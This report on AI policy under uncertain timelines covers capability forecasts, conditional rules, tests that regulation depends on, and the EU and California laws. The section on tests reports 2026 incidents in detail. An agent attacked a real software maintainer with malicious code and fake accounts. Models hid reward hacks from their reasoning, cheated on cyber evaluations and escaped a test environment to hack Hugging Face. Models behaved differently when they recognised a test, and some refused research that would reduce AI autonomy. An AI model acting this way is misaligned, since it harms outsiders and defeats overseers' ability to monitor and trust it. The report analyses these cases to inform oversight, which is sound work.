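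Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November estimate of 27 hours was based on different tasks, but it suggests that the original forecast was about right and the correction was premature.

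Given this record, a legislature should not write a law that works only if a certain capability arrives in a certain year. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Some inputs to the forecasts, such as investment in chips, are easier to predict than the date of any milestone.

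How much the disagreement matters depends on how large a burden the measure imposes. Suppose, to invent an example, that a measure prevents 10 units of harm if superhuman AI arrives before 2029 and is useless otherwise. If its burden equals 1 unit of harm, it is worth adopting at any probability above 10%, so Erdil and Kokotajlo should both support it. If its burden equals 4 units, the probability has to be above 40%, and only Kokotajlo should support it. Both agreed that governments need a plan. Governments can begin preparations that impose little burden before forecasts improve, but forecasts have to become much better before they can justify more burdensome measures to people who start from Erdil's position.

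### How far AI moves while a law is made

Suppose a law takes 24 months from first draft to enforcement. In that period, the time horizon would grow about a hundredfold if it doubles every 3.6 months, and about elevenfold if it doubles every seven months. Starting from 27 hours, it would reach tasks that take a person about 16 months of full-time work at the faster rate, or about seven weeks at the slower rate.

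Small errors in the rate become large ones over two years. If the true doubling time is 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months, the two-year increase is 67-fold or 170-fold. The trend could also bend, so the hundredfold figure is better used to compare procedures than to predict what models will do. If a regulator could revise a technical threshold in three months, the horizon would grow only 1.8-fold in that time, even at the fast rate.

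A hundredfold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete does not make it a hundred times as dangerous. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks used to measure this length come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models do worse on messier work, and METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

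The length of a task is also a poor guide to harm within a single field. Rewriting a company's accounting software could take a person months and hurt nobody, while an answer to a short question about a toxin could help a poisoner. A 50% success rate may be enough for a criminal who can try repeatedly but useless to one who gets a single attempt. The danger also depends on whether the model's safeguards hold and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Sarma and colleagues therefore want security measures to follow evidence that a capability has changed the balance between attackers and defenders.

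The calculation does show that a law should not name a particular test. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. A test that was new when legislators started drafting could be useless by the time the law required it.

### Acting before the evidence or after it

The sociologist David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can easily change a technology while it is new, but does not yet know which changes are needed. By the time the harm is obvious, people and industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended favoring decisions that are easy to reverse and continuing to look for signs that they were wrong.

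The evidence dilemma in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is a version of this, with the added difficulty that both halves may happen within a few years. Researchers face it too. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers have to prepare safeguards before anyone has clear evidence of the capabilities that would require them. A developer who prepares too early wastes some research, but a government that acts too early can impose the waste on a whole industry.

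In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other academics argued that AI policy should rest on a scientific understanding of the risks. They particularly wanted evidence of marginal risk, which is the additional harm people could do with a model compared with existing tools such as search engines. Without that evidence, a government could restrict useful models and prevent very little harm. They also wanted policymakers to decide beforehand which evidence would justify which response.

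Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof favours whoever controls the evidence. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had called for more research as a way to delay regulation. In AI, developers choose what to disclose, and researchers find it easier to study harms that have already happened and are simple to measure. They concluded that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and listed 15 measures, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

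The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and a larger group wrote in *Science* in 2025 that policy should help to generate evidence, and proposed transparency requirements and legal protection for independent researchers. The groups still disagree about what a government should do while the evidence is missing. Casper and his co-authors' argument is stronger when nobody has looked for a harm or only the developer could have found it, because the lack of evidence is then no guide to the risk. Bommasani and colleagues have the better argument when independent researchers have looked properly and found little. METR's redacted assessment is a case where Casper's argument applies, because one of the year's most important estimates rests on evidence that no legislator can read.

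### Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators write a conditional rule now, but it takes effect only when a stated capability or warning sign appears. Holden Karnofsky explained the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), mainly as something for companies to promise. For example, if a model could walk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, its developer would delay the model until it had strong security against theft. A legislature can make the same commitment a legal requirement.

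This lets people who disagree about timelines support the same rule. Someone who thinks the capability is 20 years away expects the rule to impose almost no burden until then.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make governments abandon plans based on long timelines: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. If we set the threshold for the first sign at two working weeks (80 hours), the time horizon would reach it around May 2027 if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, and around October 2027 at the seven-month rate. No one has to settle which rate is right, because the rule would take effect when the capability arrived.

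When progress is fast, the main problem is the delay between the trigger and the response. If companies need six months to put safeguards in place and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon grows 3.2-fold before the safeguards are ready. The trigger must therefore be set at about a third of the level that legislators consider dangerous. With a seven-month doubling time, it could be set at a little over half. Testing adds less delay, since METR normally needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model. However, METR's published horizons cover only public models. A developer could cross the threshold with a model it keeps for its own use, so the law would have to require tests of those models too.

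A conditional rule would also fail if one training run took a model from well below the trigger to well above the dangerous level. Shah and colleagues assume that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not cause any large jump in capability, however quickly those increases occur. If they are wrong, only a rule already in force would help.

If AI progresses slowly, a trigger usually fails through false alarms or neglect. A model might meet the trigger on a benchmark while remaining unreliable at real work, and companies would pay for safeguards that aren't needed yet. Or the trigger might go unmet for so long that the test falls out of use and the people who understood it move on. METR has found that capabilities are getting harder to measure, which makes both failures more likely. A legislature can make them less likely by naming several signs and letting a regulator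 judge the signs together.

### Keeping options open

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend very freely on becoming able to regulate well later. For that, they will need expert staff, flexible legal powers, and access to information about what developers are building. The argument has four premises: transformative AI might arrive within ten years, nobody knows what it will be like, a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and the necessary institutions take years to build.

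Winter and Bullock call the proposal radical because of the spending. Taxpayers would bear almost all of the cost, and the burden on AI companies would be negligible. Winter and Bullock think the cost is trivial compared with the stakes. In their view, even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would repay its cost a thousand times over.

However, skilled staff are limited as well as money. Companies and governments draw on the same few hundred people to test frontier models, and an agency that assigns them to a measure with a 5% chance of working takes them away from a better one. The argument also holds only if the measure does no harm when it fails to help. A measure with a 5% chance of helping and a 5% chance of making things worse needs a more careful argument.

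Optionality works well if progress is slow. Winter and Bullock accept that the preparations would be mostly redundant if progress plateaued, in which case taxpayers would lose some money and companies very little. It also works well if transformative AI is five or ten years away, which is long enough to build an agency.

Winter and Bullock's own fourth premise makes a fast future harder to handle. If institutions take years to build and AI automates AI research in 2027, the institutions will not be ready. Winter and Bullock say that a substantive response could be necessary and politically inevitable if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. But they leave governments to recognise that moment, which is the problem the evidence dilemma describes. By then, companies would also be richer, more influential and better able to resist. Conditional rules would make optionality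 more credible, because the decision to act would already be law before anyone had to argue for it in a crisis. Kokotajlo's group, by contrast, wants a pause or substantial pacing immediately on the basis of its forecasts.

### Choosing research without a date

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that work on a specific danger is usually better done late, when people know what the danger looks like. Someone who wrote detailed safety procedures for AI in 2005 would have planned for the wrong systems. Ord identified three kinds of work that are better done early: changing the direction of a field before it becomes fixed, improving one's own skills, and attracting more people and money.

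If the date were known, a research community could follow that order, recruiting at the beginning and working on specific safeguards near the end. Without a date, it does not know which stage it is in. A five-year doctoral programme is an excellent investment if transformative AI arrives in 2040, but it produces no researchers in time if transformative AI arrives in 2027.

In *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to favour work aimed at an early arrival. If the danger comes late, many more people will have worked on it by then, so one more researcher today makes less difference. Suppose researchers manage 100 person-years of work before an early arrival and 1,000 before a late one, and that the value of another person-year falls in proportion to the total. An extra person-year is then worth ten times as much in the early case as in the late one.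 Even with a 20% chance of an early arrival, work aimed at that case is worth 2.5 times as much on average as work aimed at the late case. The advantage disappears if an early arrival leaves too little time for any research to matter, or if nobody would adopt the results.

For similar reasons, Google DeepMind prefers safeguards that fit today's training process. Shah and colleagues call their approach "anytime" because a developer could deploy the safeguards quickly whenever they became necessary. They use forecasts to estimate when a model will reach a particular dangerous capability, so that the safeguards against it are ready by then. This is a narrower task than predicting superintelligence, and they leave the problems of much more powerful systems for later.

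Anytime methods work well if AI progress is fast, as long as capabilities rise without large jumps. If progress is slow, they still protect current models, but a research community that worked only on them would never develop the approaches that take longer and offer firmer guarantees. Some researchers should therefore work on those slower approaches, even if most do not. Developers with products to release have little reason to pay for this work, so it is a natural use of public money.

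Very fast progress would leave people little time to do safety research themselves, and Shah and colleagues expect AI to take over more of it. METR's results on tasks that require judgement are discouraging. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can most easily train models on work that a computer can check, which includes much of capability research. If safety research depends more on judgement, AI will accelerate it less, and it will fall further behind capability research just when progress is fastest.

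### The case for slow progress

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around them. By the same reasoning, a model that can do a task in a laboratory still has to become reliable, fit into an organisation and be approved by its lawyers, and a better model does not speed up any of these steps.

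Evidence from inside the AI companies supports part of this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's benchmark with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models managed in practice, and 41 times as long as those at Google. OpenAI's real-world figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark projections did.

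A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if real work improved as fast as the benchmark, it would be 18 months behind. The slow growth is therefore stronger evidence for Naam's view than the size of the gap, but it was measured over only four months. The comparison also uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Naam criticises Anthropic for withholding the details.

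Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over policies that restrict who may develop powerful models. They warn that such restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security. If they are right about the pace, most ordinary regulatory methods will work. Regulators can wait for incidents, investigate them and amend the rules, as they did with aircraft.

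Slow adoption gives less protection against dangers that arise before adoption. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 had no customers yet. An AI company can also use a new model for its own research the day training ends, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. Narayanan acknowledges this exception in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), where he defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself. His disagreement with Kokotajlo is now mostly about whether that is happening. Both sides could accept a rule requiring developers to report how much of their research is done by AI.

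### Whether early rules lock in mistakes

Winter and Bullock object to early regulation mainly because governments have a poor record of predicting how a technology will develop. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to deal with home copying of digital music. Personal computers made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They also blame heavy regulation of nuclear power for air pollution that has caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. A wrong prediction does more damage when the law is hard to change, which they say is often the case. An AI law that prescribed today's safety methods could force companies to keep using them after researchers had found better ones.

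The objection is strong against laws that specify a technology or a test, but weaker against duties to report incidents, give assessors access or show that a model is safe, because these duties do not depend on how the model works. A legislature can put such duties in the statute and leave the thresholds and tests to a regulator, with each threshold expiring after a year or two unless the regulator renews it. The duties should probably not expire, because each renewal would give companies a chance to defeat them. American carmakers, for example, repeatedly won postponements of emission limits.

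Collingridge observed that waiting can lock in mistakes as well. Customers come to depend on unsafe products, and companies build data centres that are hard to inspect. A government that has put off all regulation may then legislate in a panic after a disaster. Winter and Bullock also fear this, and they exempt information-gathering and institution-building from their objection, so it applies mainly to technical rules that are early, detailed and permanent.

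The next table lists the most useful research and rules for each belief about timelines. Someone who doesn't know which belief is right should start with the last row, because a mistake about the date does the least harm there.

| Timelines | Research that pays off | Rules that pay off |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Safeguards that fit today's training process; ways to check safety research done by AI | Duties that existing agencies can enforce now; limits based on counting chips |
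| Long | Methods with firmer guarantees; training new researchers | Specialist regulators; approval based on well-tested evaluations; liability |
| Unknown | Anytime methods; better measures of capability and danger | Disclosure and incident reporting; conditional rules; thresholds that expire |

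## Experiments on the tests that rules depend on

Conditional rules and approval rules both need tests that show what a model can and will do. Many of those tests did not exist when governments started writing AI rules. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with what researchers could do at the time, and found several requirements that nobody knew how to meet.

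The EU's AI Act, for example, tells developers of the largest general models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Many risks had no evaluation, and researchers were unsure whether the existing ones measured the right thing. The EU and the United States both wanted companies to report large training runs, but regulators had no way to detect unreported ones. The American order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also asked how companies protected their models from theft, which had proved difficult to prevent. Governments were also short of people. Reuel and colleagues cite American figures showing that less than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government and over 65% went to private companies.

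*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) named the field that would fill these gaps. Technical AI governance means technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI. Unlike alignment research, it doesn't try to make models themselves safer. A method for proving where a chip is located, for example, helps a government enforce a limit on chips. The field also covers evaluations, access for outside researchers, checks on developers' claims and protection against theft. Some of these aims can conflict, such as when giving many outsiders access to a model makes it harder to secure.

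Access has improved most clearly since then. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has read the full reasoning text that eight recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI produced while working on tasks. When METR assessed research inside Anthropic in October 2026, Anthropic could redact the results, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether the missing evidence mattered. But outsiders still know little about training. AISI could only guess why the models it studied misbehaved, because it lacked the developers' training data and records.

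Researchers have also built many more evaluations. The 2026 experiments raise the problem that a model may behave differently because it is being tested, which the 2024 reviews barely discussed.

### An attack during a safety test

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. Its *Incident Report* explains that it ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out everything the models could do. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting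 real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether better information would have stopped the model. The researchers recreated the moment before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet, and edited the summary of earlier work the model was relying on. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

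After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when the researchers asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when they let it continue working, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced attacks to three samples out of 25. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people.

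Mythos 5 would therefore have passed a required test that consisted of questions about right and wrong. Requiring companies to monitor a model's reasoning might not have caught the attack either. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for continuing, and all the ones they identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic had reported a similar incident of its own, in which its monitor would probably have accepted the model's excuse.

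The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. The next table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not try, the main explanation in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
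| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

A law that approved any model that attacked in at most 1% of runs would approve both GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, which had identical scores. But GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so the result might be very different if the attack were easier or if a more capable version of the model were trained.

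The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret because these models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. They raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

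If Mythos 5.1 was no better aligned than Mythos 5, it never attacked when it recognised a test and attacked 60% of the time when it did not. It would then have had to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs to reach an overall attack rate of 0.3%. That is possible, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, but such a high figure makes at least some real improvement likely. A regulator would still not know the attack rate outside tests, which could be many times higher than 0.3%.

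Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% figure might overstate what it would do on the real internet. AISI advises treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has identified a simulation. After all, Mythos 5 attacked a real person it described as simulated.

More realistic tests help. In late 2025, UK AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models were much less likely to consider that they might be in a test. But researchers have to keep improving the simulations as models get better at spotting them, which is another reason laws should not name a particular test.

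### Models that learn what the grader wants

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developer intends or whatever the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

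The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The late version did so 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. The effect of changing which behavior the grader was said to reward therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

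Under an approval rule that allowed broken promises in up to 10% of tests, the late version would have passed if it expected the test to reward honesty. The same model would break 87% of its promises in a setting where it expected a reward for finishing. Ordering the developer to retrain a model that failed might not help either. Retraining could teach the model which behaviour that test rewards, improving its score without changing what it does elsewhere.

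The experiment shows that more reinforcement learning can make a good score less informative, and developers are increasingly using it. Released models may not be this bad, since companies add safety training before release.

Google found a related problem in a small training run that was not part of any released model. The run accidentally penalised a model for writing in its reasoning about reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

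If the 26% applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, and those it discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. A regulator who tracked the wording of the model's reasoning would have recorded a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A law that relies on monitoring this reasoning would need to prohibit such penalties too, or at least require developers to disclose them.

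### Safety scores that track capability

Some safety tests reward a model simply for being more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested dozens of models on a range of capability benchmarks, combined each model's results into a single capability score, and measured how closely common safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgement. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

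Whether safety scores rose with capability sometimes depended on the scoring method. One measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy also rewards correct answers, so scores on it rose with capability, while scores on a measure that isolated confidence hardly did. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, safety scores fell as capability rose, because more capable models have more of that knowledge.

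If a law had required each new model to beat the last one on a truthfulness benchmark, developers could have complied by training larger models, which would also have had more dangerous knowledge. Regulators can avoid this by comparing each model with others of the same capability, much as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* proposed for judging research.

Later work tried to design tests that separate the two. The MASK benchmark, which Ren and another group of colleagues published in 2025, measures honesty apart from accuracy. It first asks a model a neutral question to establish what the model believes, then pressures it to say something else. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. AISI's comparison of Mythos 5's answers with its actions is similar, and it is harder to pass simply by knowing more.

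In January, METR (2026) noted that its capability test suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. This is largely why its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 soon afterwards ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra points out that the suite had few very long tasks, and that their human completion times were often guesses.

The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. A rule triggered at a horizon of 24 hours could have taken effect many months too early or too late, and the regulator could not have known which. Kinniment and colleagues published results on harder tasks in November, almost ten months after METR's January note. At that rate, horizons grow more than sixfold in that time. A regulator who depends on one organisation's test should therefore pay for its replacement well before the test becomes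 too easy to measure new models.

Models may also cheat on tests. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. If a model uses a shortcut to get an answer, its score can overstate the skill the test was meant to measure. A rule based on the raw score might then restrict a model for an ability it lacks, while nobody investigates the cheating, which may be the more worrying finding.

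### Measuring how fast safety research works

The productivity of safety research determines which combinations of limits on risk and delay a regulator can promise, so measuring it would be very useful. The experiments of 2026 provide only partial measurements.

The test suggests that safety work was extraordinarily productive at one company and lost ground at OpenAI. The figure fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. If real, that is a 200-fold reduction, or between seven and eight halvings, which in Gan's model would take about 22 months with all of a developer's computing power devoted to safety. On the same test, the figure for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% and then 32%.

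Neither reading is reliable. The Anthropic figures may partly reflect test awareness, and the latest OpenAI figure may partly reflect the model treating its surroundings as fake. GPT-5.5 had also been held back mainly by obstacles that a more capable model could overcome. The test covers only one type of misbehaviour, whereas Gan's productivity concerns the total chance of a catastrophe.

AISI detected the incident on 28 July, investigated it with Anthropic's cooperation, and published its analysis 87 days later, on 23 October. It established a good deal about how Mythos 5 behaved, but not what in the model's training had caused it to behave that way. By the time the analysis was published, AISI had already tested newer models.

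Research done by AI could speed this up, but METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic covers AI research and development as a whole. If only capability research doubled in speed, then during the year researchers might need to solve a safety problem, capabilities would advance as much as they previously did in two years.

The evaluations that models designed for METR were poor, which suggests that safety research might gain less from AI, since much of it depends on judgement. But safety research also includes a lot of coding and running experiments, which AI does well, so the gain is unlikely to be zero.

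AI may also help less with safety research than with other work. Two Claude models from 2025, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, often refused to help with research that would reduce models' autonomy. Developers can probably train away most refusals, but a model that quietly did such work badly would be harder to detect.

A better measurement would compare how well teams fix the same known flaws when given different amounts of time, computing power or AI help. Other researchers would then check the repaired models with tests the teams had not seen. This would still measure progress on known flaws rather than the chance of catastrophe, but a regulator could use it to rule out the most optimistic or pessimistic guesses.

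### Whether a bad test is worse than none

Critics of mandatory testing argue that unreliable tests give false assurance, so a law that relies on them could leave the public less safe than no law would. The evidence above makes this a serious objection, but whether it is right depends on what people do after a model passes.

Suppose 20 out of 100 models would cause serious harm without precautions, and that ordinary precautions, such as monitoring and limits on internet access, prevent the harm in three-quarters of those cases. Without testing, five models do harm. Now add a test that catches 12 of the 20 dangerous models, leaving eight that pass. If developers keep their precautions, only two models do harm. If they drop the precautions for every model that passes, all eight do harm, which is three more than without testing, because the test prevents less harm than the precautions it replaced.

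Passing a test should not entitle a developer to remove other safeguards. UK AISI took this approach after its own incident, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) insists that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. A failed test is usually much better evidence than a passed one, because a model may behave well in a test for many reasons. A law can therefore impose restrictions as soon as a model fails and require several kinds of evidence before lifting them.

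Testing also carries risks. The AISI incident happened during an evaluation, as did four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In those four, a setup mistake had connected the models to the open internet. A law that requires more tests of dangerous capabilities should therefore set security standards for whoever runs the tests.

Incident reports can also give false assurance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents. Outside scrutiny led to the correction, because the company discovered a fourth incident, dating from January, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A regulator who had accepted the first report would have had an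 incomplete account, even though the company was apparently trying to be thorough.

The objection is strongest against laws that make one test the only barrier to release, especially if the developer runs it, as the EU's AI Act allows. Before relying on such a test, a government could measure how much it misses by trying it on models in which researchers have planted flaws. Højmark and colleagues did this with a model that others had trained to cheat for reward. Their measure of how far the grader's preferences swayed the model's behaviour rose from 33 percentage points in the unmodified model to 86 in the trained one. Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the result would be an upper estimate of how well the test works. If a test misses even planted flaws, a regulator has good reason not to base any decision on a pass.

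## Laws in force and the division of work between researchers and regulators

No law in the United States or the EU requires a frontier developer to pass a government test before releasing a model. Instead, developers must document how they manage the most serious risks, follow those plans, and report certain failures. These duties depend heavily on safety research, because a company must decide which tests to run and which results should stop a release.

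### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to break its safeguards. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

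These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a developer to fix problems, according to Gao (高, 2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

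A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Under its safety chapter, a developer defines in advance which levels of risk it will accept, sends the AI Office a report on each model, and usually brings in outside evaluators. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. A company that doesn't sign the code must show that it meets the same duties by other means.

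The words "state of the art" let the law keep up with research without an amendment. When somebody publishes a better test, developers have to take it into account. But this gives a company a reason to keep a demanding new test secret, since publishing it would raise the standard the company has to meet. American carmakers once had a similar incentive to hold back emission controls. Publicly funded researchers weaken this incentive because they can publish a test even if companies object.

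The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within a few months.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Safety researchers would like answers to all of these questions, but the Act does not entitle them to see the replies.

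### Three state laws with one template

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, use of outside assessors and protection against theft. The framework must also cover models the company uses internally, which matters because the most capable models are often unreleased.

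The law lets the company choose its own thresholds, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company breaks its own framework. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called it "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way out of the evidence dilemma: companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose enough for the government to check it.

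Checking compliance is the weaker part of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to do this, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Penalising companies for breaking promises without judging the promises themselves also gives companies an incentive to make vague ones.

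SB 53 gives researchers a public report on each new model, including summaries of the risk assessments. Most of the other reporting it requires is confidential. Every three months, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". From January 2027 the office will publish an annual report on these incidents, but only with the information anonymised and aggregated. The law also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but work on it begins only if the legislature funds it.

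In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The attack was the first important test of SB 53's incident rule, and the law did not cover it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls the omission a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

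The law's definitions of a critical incident leave a gap. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category requires a "catastrophic risk" to have come true, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A third covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only where the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe, and not in evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. The law therefore doesn't cover most near misses, although aviation has learned a great deal from reports of them with little harm done. Europe did no better in this case. Gao quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post.

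New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is very similar to California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act's current definitions as materially identical to California's. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists higher thresholds for the New York act, including 100 casualties, but these match the bill as the legislature first passed it, before New York amended the act.

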